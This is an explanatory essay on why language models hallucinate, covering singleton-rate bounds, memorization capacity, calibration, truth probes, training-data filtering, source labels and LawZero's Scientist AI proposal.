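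Facts that the text repeats many times are exempt too. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. Kalai and Vempala argue that few papers should appear only once in the text, because even a paper that nobody cites is usually listed on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. If this is right, the invented references to books and articles for which language models are notorious must have some other cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a network has to store much else besides article titles. In that case, letting the model consult a database of nothing but its training data would help with references, though not with a birthday missing from that data.

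Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title and a different year, all of them wrong. The dissertation is from 2001, so its title could have appeared online many times since then. But nobody reported how often it appears in the training data, so the example can't show whether the title was missing from that data or the chatbots were trained on it and failed to retain it.

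Whether more text helps with the facts that aren't exempt depends on how evenly the source mentions them. If it mentions ten million people equally often, about 37% of its statements are about people who don't appear in a collection of ten million statements. This falls to 5% with three times as much text and to 0.005% with ten times as much.

Real text mentions some people constantly and most people hardly ever. Kalai and Vempala note that in such lopsided distributions, the fraction of items that appear exactly once often stays constant however large the collection grows. Suppose the person at rank i on an endless list is mentioned in proportion to i to the power −1.25. Then about 80% of the people in any large collection appear only once, and collecting a hundred times more text reduces the share of statements about unseen people by a factor of only 2.5. Matching the source exactly would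 therefore take a prohibitive amount of data.

### Films, and made-up messages in a cave

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They took 20,000 true statements from the film database IMDb, each giving an actor, a costar, the film, and its director, genre and year. They copied each statement a random number of times, drew 5,000 from the result, and trained a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. The model then generated 5,000 statements, and any not among the original 20,000 counted as hallucinations.

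When a few films got most of the copies, the share of facts seen once (the "monofact rate") could range from 0% to 80%. The hallucination rate rose with it roughly linearly, from about 0% to 45%. When the numbers of copies followed a bell curve, the monofact rate stayed between 70% and 90%, and the relationship between the two rates was much weaker.

These results agree with the theory, but they support it less strongly than they appear to. At a monofact rate of 80%, a hallucination rate of 45% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration is at least about 35 percentage points, so these models were far from calibrated. A bigram model also makes a different kind of error because it picks the year based only on the genre. It can give a new science-fiction film the year of an old one even if it has seen both. A more varied collection offers more chances for such mix-ups and also has a higher monofact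 rate, so part of the correlation could come from the model's short context. Miao and Kearns report that models that use more context hallucinate less, as expected if this were true, but they found the same basic relationships in those models.

A second experiment used the same training statements but counted some of them twice. Counting just 312 of the 5,000 twice raised miscalibration sharply. As miscalibration rose, hallucinations fell by up to 50% in the collections with the most singletons. When all 5,000 were counted twice, both measures returned to their original values, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

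Developers usually remove duplicates from their training data, but Miao and Kearns conclude that they might do better to put some back. The model learns no new facts from duplicates, so they probably help by making it repeat familiar statements more often. Copying every document once would leave no statement that appears only once, which would bring the singleton rate down to zero without teaching the model anything. Turing's estimate works only if the statements are independent. Web pages copy each other, so a simple count of singletons would probably underestimate how much is missing.

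They also tested Gemini, a language model from Google. They invented a million sentences about people debating secret messages in obscure caves and put over 1,000 of them at a time into its prompt. When a few sentences dominated, hallucinations again rose with the monofact rate between 10% and 90%. When sentence frequencies followed the bell curve, they found no relationship in the range of monofact rates they could reach. Gemini read these sentences in its prompt and didn't learn them in training, so the test is weak evidence about pretraining.

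### Escaping the bound by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered questions only from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. By their theorem, it must therefore have a large δ.

Suppose a model is asked for birthdays it hasn't seen, and the text always answers such questions with a date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a log loss of 5.9 nats per question, and its samples are wrong 99.7% of the time. A second model, which puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the last 1% over the dates, is wrong only 1% of the time, but its loss is 10.5 nats. If such questions make up 20% of the total, the second model's δ is about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate in the bound. The first model is much better by log loss, even though the second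 would be far more useful to someone who wants to avoid false answers.

These errors therefore have two causes, in the sense defined at the start. One is limited resources, because unlimited text from the same source would remove the errors. The other is the objective, because an objective that penalized wrong answers and gave some credit for admitting ignorance would remove most of them. The text is not a cause, since every statement in it is true.

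Greedy decoding doesn't help with these questions, because the model has no information about the date and its top choice is as likely to be wrong as any other.

A model could also avoid falsehoods by reciting error-free documents, as the training-set minimizer would, but it would never produce anything new. Kalai and colleagues connect this to two theoretical papers, *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2025), which study a trade-off between validity (avoiding invalid outputs) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of valid ones). Kalai and colleagues summarize the results as showing that, for many broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to cover all the valid ones. The duplicated film statements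 are a small example of the trade-off, since the model made fewer errors by staying closer to what it had seen. Giving up breadth may be worthwhile for a model that answers factual questions, because its users don't need it to be able to produce every valid statement.

### How far the idealized facts resemble real ones

Real facts are rarely as arbitrary as the theorem assumes. Birthdays fit it unusually well because almost nothing about a person predicts them. But a person's name gives some clue to where they were born, so a model may guess an unseen birthplace correctly more often than chance. For facts that can be partly predicted, the singleton rate probably overstates the minimum error.

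But Kalai and colleagues also assume that the text contains no errors, that each fact can be stated in only one way, and that users' questions resemble the training prompts. They expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They treat every answer as right, wrong or an abstention, so a vague but correct answer like "sometime in autumn" doesn't fit neatly into any category. They also leave out cases where the prompt doesn't determine what is true, such as the family history that begins "My grandmother Anna was born in".

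In the arbitrary-facts model, the learner also remembers everything it has read, which real networks don't do. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) instead derives hallucinations from limited memory.

The reduction itself extends to models that are too simple for their task. Suppose each prompt has one correct response among at least C choices, and abstaining isn't allowed. Then

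error rate ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · (lowest misclassification rate that judges based on such models can achieve)

This bound has no δ term, so it holds even for badly calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Its prediction depends only on "out of" in both cases, so no judge based on the model can do better than chance, and the model's error rate is at least 2 · ½ · ½, or 50%. More error-free text would not help, because the model can't use the word that determines the answer.

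## Finite model size and imperfect training

A perfect predictor of web text has a log loss equal to the entropy of the text, H. A real model's loss is higher, and the excess splits into three parts. Let A be the model that someone who knew the source would choose from all those the architecture can represent. Let B be the best choice from the same architecture for someone who has only the collected documents. Let C be the model that training actually produces. With L for the expected loss on new text,

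L(C) − H = [L(A) − H] + [L(B) − L(A)] + [L(C) − L(B)]

The first bracket is the extra loss from what the architecture cannot represent, the second is the extra loss from information missing from the sample, and the third is the extra loss from what optimization failed to find. The first two are never negative. The third can be negative by luck, but not on average, because B is by definition the best choice on average.

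B is a version of the best predictor from finite data. If B were instead the model with the lowest loss on the training set, it would have an enormous loss on new pages. A developer who stopped training early would then have a model with lower loss on new pages than B, which would make the optimization error negative.

For example, suppose that people ask equally often about the birthdays of 100 people. The architecture has room for 90 birthdays, the collection contains 80 of them, and the model learns 60 in training. Each birthday the model hasn't learned adds ln 365, or 5.9 nats, to its loss whenever it comes up.

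| Part of the excess loss | Birthdays lost | Nats per question | What the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 10 | 0.59 | Facts it has no room for, however often the text states them |
| Sample | 10 | 0.59 | Facts that the collected text never states |
| Optimization | 20 | 1.18 | Facts that the text states and the model had room for |

A program that samples answers from this model is wrong 39.9% of the time, and a user can't tell which part caused a given wrong date. The parts also interact. If the architecture had room for only 70 birthdays, its part would grow to 1.77 nats. The sample's part would fall to zero, and collecting more text wouldn't help, because the missing 20 birthdays wouldn't have fitted anyway.

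### Pronouns, letters and scientists

The trigram model from the previous section makes an error that comes entirely from its architecture. Because its context doesn't include the "She" or "He" that began the sentence, it gives "her mind" the same probability a in both cases, and "his mind" the same probability b. If the two sentences are equally common, the model is right with probability (a + b)/2, which is at most one half. Its excess loss on the pronoun is at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats, no matter how much text it trains on or for how long.

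A model that looked up the previous eight words in a table could use the "She". But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word contexts and 10³² eight-word ones, and hardly any of the eight-word contexts occur in any collection of text. Kalai and colleagues point out that such models need exponentially more data as the context gets longer. Lengthening the context would therefore reduce the error due to the architecture but increase the error due to the limited sample. Neural networks avoid most of this trade-off because they treat similar contexts alike.

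Counting letters is a less clear case. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

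The models receive the word as four tokens, so to answer at once, a model must have learned how each token is spelled and count the letters without writing anything down. Spelling the word out turns this into a series of easy steps. Kalai and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor model, assuming that V3 and R1 learned from similar data. They add that unusual questions may also contribute. Unlike the trigram model's error, this one doesn't show that the network lacks the necessary information, since it may be able to count the letters in several steps even if it can't in one.

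A model can also have the right facts and still answer wrongly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as choices. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of current models without web access had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

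Hu and colleagues attribute the mistake to associations that are frequent in the training text, such as the one between relativity and Einstein. Their evidence is behavioral, so it can't confirm what happens inside the network. A perfect predictor wouldn't make this mistake if people who write such descriptions normally name the right scientist. The mistake would then come from limited resources other than storage.

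### How many facts fit

To measure how much a model has stored, researchers need facts that it can't infer from other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together contain about 48 bits of information per person. They trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people, then used how well each model predicted the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

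After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and several architectures. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 models stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one statement of the fact, often in new words, so a single pass through the web can expose a model to a famous fact a million times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens instead. Such strings contain a known amount of information and no patterns, so any improvement over random guessing must come from memory. As the researchers added strings, the amount each model stored rose and then leveled off, at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit precision and 3.8 with 32-bit precision. Doubling the precision therefore added little. These figures differ from Allen-Zhu and Li's partly because a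 model trained on biographies has to learn English sentences as well as the facts in them.

The newest measurement is consistent with the lower figure, although its main claim sounds very different. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. Each fact had the form "Paris, capital of, France", and every name was a single token. They found that the number of facts a one-layer network can hold grows exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

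However, the network also needs one such list for every name, and the number of names grew with the number of facts. The largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that learned this set had about 316,000 parameters in the table of names and about 4,600 elsewhere. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues measured 2.04–2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest sets. The exponential growth held over the range they tested, but it doesn't mean that a model can store many more facts with few extra parameters.

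The table shows how many birthdays a model with 7 billion parameters could store, at 8.5 bits for each day and month. The estimates rest on three assumptions: the model uses all its capacity for useful facts on birthdays, recognizing every name takes up none of that capacity, and the model stores facts as efficiently as the smaller models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. In the last two rows, seven out of eight training tokens are "junk", meaning text without useful facts.

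| Training | Bits per parameter | Birthdays stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 1.6 billion |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 820 million |
| 1,000 exposures, with junk | 0.77 | 630 million |
| 100 exposures, with junk | 0.05 | 41 million |

A model with the same number of parameters stores 40 times as many birthdays under the best conditions as under the worst. Allen-Zhu and Li think that 14 billion bits, the capacity in the top row, is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They are guessing how much knowledge a word carries, but their estimate suggests that the number of parameters is often not the main limit on factual knowledge. If a model can't recall a birthday from a single obituary, the more likely reason is that the birthday appeared only once in training, not that the model had no room for it.

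Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or about one five-hundredth of a bit per training token. A model of this size is therefore too small to be the training-set minimizer, which recites its documents.

### What happens when memory runs short

Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that when a model with too little memory has to judge whether claims are true, forgetting some facts and giving them low confidence isn't the best strategy. In their setup, a small set of random facts is mixed with a vast number of plausible false claims. The model assigns each claim a probability of being true, and is scored by log loss on both the facts and the false claims.

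For a fixed amount of memory, the best model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims zero, but it gives a fraction q of them exactly the same confidence as the facts. The memory this requires is

bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 2 bits per fact, the model accepts a quarter of the false claims. With 10 bits, it accepts about one in a thousand, which can still be millions if there are billions of plausible falsehoods. Making the model abstain when its confidence is below some threshold can't separate these claims from the facts, because it is equally confident in both.

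Guo and Li tested the prediction on small networks that learned to recognize 15,145 random strings, and some false strings got confidence scores as high as real ones. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters to recognize 10,000 real book numbers or random IDs, and it needed 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum. These results support the theorem well in its own setting. But the models learned from claims labeled true or false, which pretraining doesn't provide, so we can't infer from the theorem how often a text predictor will invent facts. The theorem does show that limited memory can produce confident errors even when the objective rewards accuracy.

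### Facts that would have fitted

The optimization part is the hardest to measure, since nobody knows the best parameters for a large network. In small networks, researchers can compare one training procedure with another. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters they needed outside the table of names grew as roughly the 1.5th power of the number of facts, so doubling the facts required about 2.8 times as many. With fuller tuning and the same architecture, the number grew far more slowly.

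Better tuning also helped the networks use patterns. In one set of facts, every relation worked in both directions, as with siblings. A network that learns this can store half of the facts and infer the rest. Fully tuned networks needed fewer parameters for these facts than for random ones, but networks with limited tuning needed just as many for both. *Capacity Matters* (2025) describes a more realistic example of the same problem, in which small models trained on sentences from a medical database sometimes failed to memorize all of them despite having enough capacity.

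These experiments show why it is risky to infer from a wrong answer that a model was too small, since it may have seen the fact too few times in training. Basareh and colleagues showed their networks each fact up to 40,000 times, and the networks converged much more slowly near the smallest size that worked. No developer could repeat every fact on the web that many times.

### How close real base models are to the optimum

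We can't calculate a real model's excess loss, because we don't know the entropy of web text, but we can check the model's calibration to see whether one kind of easy improvement remains. As the rescaling argument in the previous section showed, a badly calibrated model could reduce its log loss by adjusting its probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its most probable answers is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of that confidence would reduce the loss.

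The early evidence concerns multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied whether the option a model favors is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues cite this paper among studies where base models' calibration on such questions improved with size. The GPT-4 result from the previous section, that calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, comes from two histograms that OpenAI published in 2023. There too, calibration was measured on whether the model's answer of A, B, C or D was correct.

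An open question can be answered correctly in many wordings, unlike a multiple-choice question, whose answer is a single token. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They treated the largest group's share of the 50 as the model's confidence that this group's meaning matches the reference answer. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

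Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example responses but became much worse after preference tuning, which doesn't use a proper scoring rule.

Base models also became underconfident, and so poorly calibrated, when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a network can adjust the probability of an answer only if it can predict, before the first token, which answers it is likely to give. It usually can't do this if it hasn't yet worked out the solution. In support, they found that base models were better calibrated in settings where the models could more easily learn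 to predict their own answers.

A model can be calibrated in this sense and still be far from the perfect predictor. Suppose a small model assigns 30% probability to its top answer on every question and is right 30% of the time, while a large one assigns 80% and is right 80% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the small model makes 3.5 times as many errors. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and calibration error in base models that answered directly.

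How well a model's probabilities match the truth also depends on the questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a poor match on TruthfulQA because its questions involve common misconceptions.

### What larger models, repetition and retrieval can fix

If a model makes an error because of its limited size or training, the obvious remedies are a larger model, more training on rare facts, and retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

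Larger models recall more rare facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from well-known facts to the specialties of little-cited researchers. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of correct answers, and the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

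Newer models of the same size were not significantly more accurate, even though better training has helped small models catch up on reasoning tests. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a margin of error that includes zero. But Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes the relationship between size and accuracy look more consistent. The score counts only correct answers, so an answer of "I don't know" scores the same as a made-up one. Rising scores therefore don't prove that false answers became rarer.

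Making models larger has not fixed every error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted letters despite its 600 billion parameters, and base models' calibration over meanings was about the same at every size. On TruthfulQA, the larger of the early models gave more false answers, mainly because they answered more often. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training text verbatim when they are larger, when the text occurs more often, and when the prompt includes more of it. This helps if the text is accurate, but it also makes models more likely to repeat a widely copied misprint.

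Repeating facts helps a model store them, but it uses many training tokens. Going from 100 to 1,000 exposures doubled what Allen-Zhu and Li's GPT-2 models stored when the training data contained no junk, and raised it about fifteenfold with junk. Each of their biographies takes roughly 80 tokens, so the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would cover about 74 million people at 1,000 exposures each. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need only about 1.8 billion parameters to store those biographies. A large model would therefore run out of training text long before it ran out of capacity. Developers can repeat selected facts, such as drug doses, but not everything that someone might ask about.

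Retrieval avoids the storage problem, since a document in the prompt doesn't have to fit into the parameters. It can also supply facts that the training text never contained. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which models were unreliable on less popular facts, and retrieval helped with facts they couldn't recall. Guo and Li conclude that external memory removes the limit in their theorem, though they didn't test this.

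But a model can also fail to use what is in its prompt. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions in which the prompt ruled out the tempting answer. In a similar example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the 500 questions, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini models, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

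The effect of retrieval on truthfulness also depends on which pages the program finds. If it fetches a page that says a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a better text predictor will be more likely to repeat the claim.

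## Remedies that keep log loss: prompts, filtered text and source labels

A perfect predictor of web text might give the mirror superstition a probability of 70% after one prompt and 5% after another. Developers who want true answers could therefore keep the log loss and write a better prompt, remove false pages from the training data, or label pages by source.

### Asking for the truth

Prompting is the easiest of these remedies to apply because it needs no training. Putting "written by an expert" above a question makes the model give more weight to the kinds of author who use that phrase. In the earlier example, careful and careless authors each write half of the web. Careful authors answer truthfully 90% of the time and careless authors 20%. If careful authors put the phrase above 2% of their answers and careless authors put it above 1% of theirs, the model gives careful authors a weight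 of two thirds, and the probability of a true answer rises from 55% to 67%. No description of the author can raise it above 90% here, because even the careful authors are wrong 10% of the time.

Why not put "The following is true" above the answer? By Bayes' rule, the effect of any phrase is

odds of a true answer after the phrase = odds before it × P(phrase | true answer) / P(phrase | false answer)

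Adding "the following is true" to a prompt can make a false answer more likely, because people write the phrase above chain letters and conspiracy theories and seldom above claims that nobody doubts. Suppose 70 of 100 pages that answer a question repeat a superstition and 30 give the true answer, and the phrase appears on 10% of the superstitious pages but only 5% of the others. On average, it then precedes 7 false answers and 1.5 true ones, so adding it to the prompt raises the probability of the superstition from 70% to 82%. If skeptics used the phrase at a higher rate than believers, adding it would help.

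A prompt can also describe an author who doesn't exist. The web has no answers by an expert who has never been wrong, but it has advertisements and novels that mention such people, and a perfect predictor would continue the prompt the way those texts do. Prompts that describe realistic authors work to some extent. The "helpful" prompt that Lin and colleagues gave to GPT-3 made its informative answers more accurate, but most were still false.

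### Predicting mistakes without sharing them

A perfect predictor would be limited by the accuracy of human authors, even though prediction can be harder than writing. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author only has to multiply, say, 83 by 97. The predictor sees 8,051 first and has to factor it, which becomes extremely hard when the primes are large. Similarly, a scientist can write down what an experiment showed, while a predictor has to work out the result from the description of the method. Yudkowsky concludes that the task wouldn't be trivial even for a system as intelligent as the smartest person who wrote on the web.

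He applies the same reasoning to mistakes. An actress who correctly guesses which errors the person she plays will make need not be as error-prone as that person. On this view, a model that outputs a superstition may have predicted other people's mistake without making it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in his reply that models would become much smarter than people in the limit. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. Someone who wants to know how a news story will end can ask the model for the outcome, or have it continue a person's notes reasoning through the story step by step. If the notes give better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models got close to the limit, so he thought the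 question would remain empirical.

He also doubted that we can learn much about real models from the difficulty of perfect prediction. In a game of rock paper scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet a program that wins a third of its games is unimpressive. Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that the simplest way for a predictor with limited resources to predict a systematic error will often be to emulate the process that produced it. Such a model might not contain the right answer at all.

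Yudkowsky's claim about the limit seems right, but it doesn't follow that a perfect predictor would print what it knows. Let w stand for the relevant fact about the world. Then

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(w | prompt) · p(answer | w, prompt)

The first factor is the information the predictor has about the world, and the second is what authors write when the world is that way. Information about a fact therefore changes the prediction only if the fact influenced what people wrote. On the page of primes, authors print the correct factorizations, so a predictor that can compute them will print them too. But people repeat the mirror superstition whether or not mirrors affect anyone's luck, so a predictor with accurate information about mirrors would still forecast 70%, like the folklorist who knew better.

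### Looking for the truth inside the network

If a network represents more than it outputs, researchers might be able to read the truth from its internal state. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest why a text predictor would represent truthfulness. People who are right about one topic tend to be right about others, so a network can predict text better by grouping them into a "truthful persona".

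"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" (Joshi et al., 2023) reports that a simple classifier, called a probe, could predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be truthful, before the model generated it. Fine-tuning a model on a set of facts made it more truthful on topics those facts did not cover. The researchers also trained models on arithmetic statements by simulated authors, some truthful and some not. The models learned to separate true statements from false ones and generalized truthfulness from one author to another, but only if the truthful authors shared a way of producing their statements.

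If real models work like this, evidence that an author is reliable about history should also make the model's answers about medicine more accurate. But if people who are right about medicine and history also tend to believe, falsely, that sugar makes children hyperactive, a truthful persona based on them will include that belief.

Other researchers have looked for a direction in the internal state that corresponds to truth itself. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues searched without true/false labels for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, since the two can't both be true. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when a prompt led the models to answer wrongly. In *The Geometry of Truth*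 (2023), Marks and Tegmark found directions that carried over from one set of simple statements to another. They could make a model treat false statements as true, or true ones as false, by shifting its internal state along such a direction.

However, many properties besides truth reverse when a statement is negated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition Burns and colleagues relied on. In their experiments, methods of this kind found the most prominent feature, which did not always represent the model's knowledge.

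One feature of particular concern is whether an educated reader would accept the statement. Representing this feature would help a model predict text, and on most test questions it agrees with the truth. The experiments therefore give good evidence that networks contain information about the truth of simple, uncontroversial statements, but much less reason to expect a correct reading on a question that educated people usually get wrong.

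### Removing false text

Developers can also filter the pages. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the false answers to the mirror question and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. That leaves 7 of the original 70 false answers and 27 of the original 30 true ones, so a perfect predictor of the filtered text gives the superstition a probability of about 21%.

This requires a filter that is more accurate than the pages. A filter biased toward the popular belief might remove only 10% of the false answers and 30% of the true ones. That would leave 63 false answers and 21 true ones, raising the probability of the superstition to 75%. Even a filter that accurately detects false sentences can do harm, because it may remove pages that debunk a superstition, which usually state it first.

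Someone also has to decide what counts as false. A computer can check arithmetic, and birth records can confirm many birthdays, but scientists disagree about many findings and later reject some they once accepted. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, mentions the claim that Newton's laws govern a satellite's motion. One engineer might call it true, while another might object that relativistic corrections matter. A filter based on majority or expert opinion would keep the errors that most people or most experts believe.

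Even if the filter were perfect, the model would invent birthdays that it hadn't seen. It would also have little experience with falsehoods, which users will still put in prompts. If someone asks why a broken mirror brings bad luck, a model that has never seen anyone reject the idea might give a reason.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limit with a different kind of filtering. The researchers removed text about potentially dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked that knowledge and were hard to teach it through further training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt. If the same holds for superstitions, filtering will make a model less likely to bring them up but may not stop it from repeating them after a user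 does.

Evidence about filtering for truth is harder to interpret. Gopher scored better on TruthfulQA than the original GPT-3 models, possibly because its training text was more scientific, but it differed from them in other ways too.

### Labeling text instead of removing it

The phrase "The following is true" was a poor guide because anyone can write it. Developers could instead have a checker review the pages before training and write "approved" above those that pass. Suppose the checker makes the same decisions as the first filter, approving 7 false answers and 27 true ones. After the word "approved", a perfect predictor gives the superstition a probability of 21%, just as if the other pages had been deleted. This holds in general because the approved pages are exactly those the filter would have kept, so the checker's mistakes have the same effect as the filter's.

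Labeling pages instead of filtering them lets a real network learn from the pages a filter would remove. Those pages contain grammar, true statements about other topics, and information about what people get wrong.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of labeling in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored training text for toxicity, personal information or coding style, and marked each passage as good or bad. They then trained models on the marked text with ordinary log loss and prompted them with the "good" mark. This reduced undesirable output by up to tenfold, and the researchers preferred it to the other methods they tested, including filtering, because it reduced the models' abilities only slightly. But a program can judge toxicity or coding style far more easily than truth, so the result doesn't show that developers could label truth equally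 well.

A label can also identify a source without judging it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each page's web address before its text, then left the addresses out during the last part of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the test results of an ordinarily trained model while using a third less data. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address reduced harmful output. An invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to common-knowledge questions, presumably because the model had learned how addresses generally relate to content.

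In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each training document an identifier and taught models to cite the document behind an answer. Readers can use the citation to decide whether to trust the answer, but an accurate citation can still point to a page that makes a false claim, such as that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

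Language models can also learn which labels mark reliable text. *Implicit Meta-learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) marked definitions of made-up names with one of two meaningless strings. The first string marked definitions that agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and the second marked definitions that did not. After further training on new definitions, the model relied more on those marked with the first string.

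Labeling a claim as false could still help teach a model the claim. Suppose a page says "The following claim is false" and then states that broken mirrors bring bad luck. Log loss rewards the model for predicting the superstition in that position. A perfect predictor would confine that prediction to this context, but a real network may not. In Li and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, the model still favored the newspaper's version of a fact when the prompt was in the style of a novel. A network might similarly learn a claim without the warning above it. Writing "broken mirrors do not bring bad luck" should be safer, because the model then has to predict the denial.

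Even a perfectly informed label only reweights what people already write, so its effect can be small. Tom Shlomi, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. He argued that if chess records named the winner first, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level after a prompt announcing that its side wins. But suppose strong players choose the usual move in 99% of games and win half of them, and choose a brilliant move in the other 1% and win 90% of those. Only 1.8% of the games they win contain the brilliant move, so the predictor would still almost always play the usual one after such a prompt.

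A perfectly reliable truth label would have a stronger effect than the winner's name, because it would rule out every false answer. It still couldn't make the model give an answer that no author would write.

### LawZero's proposal

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to combine source labels with a different prediction target. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that a statement is true.

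The first step is epistemic contextualization, rewriting the training text so that "someone said X" and "X is true" have different forms. Direct measurements, computed results and proven statements are still stated as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of what a source said and when. A forum post about mirrors might become "A user of this forum wrote in 2019 that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck". This record is true even though the superstition is false. Bengio and colleagues do the same with a statement from the Flat Earth Society's website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

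If training stopped there, the model would be very good at predicting who says what. The design therefore also has the model infer variables for whether the claims themselves are true. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted X, the candidate explanations must include "X is true". A component called the Explainer proposes other explanations, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to all of them.

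For the mirror superstition, the inference uses Bayes' rule:

odds that X is true, given the records = prior odds × P(records | X is true) / P(records | X is false)

Suppose the Predictor starts with a 1% probability that broken mirrors bring bad luck, and is then given 70 pages containing that claim. Its new probability depends on its model of why people wrote those pages.

| How the Predictor explains the 70 pages | Ratio in the formula | Probability that the superstition is true |
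|---|---|---|
| People would repeat it equally often if it were false | 1 | 1% |
| All are copies of one story, which is 1.1 times as likely if it is true | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Each is independent evidence, 1.1 times as likely if it is true | 1.1⁷⁰, or about 790 | 89% |

Fornasiere and colleagues say that if the internet were flooded with claims that the Earth is flat, contextualized training would teach a model more about the people making the claims, without necessarily making it agree with them. As the table shows, attributing every page to its source doesn't help if the model treats 70 copies of a claim as 70 independent sources.

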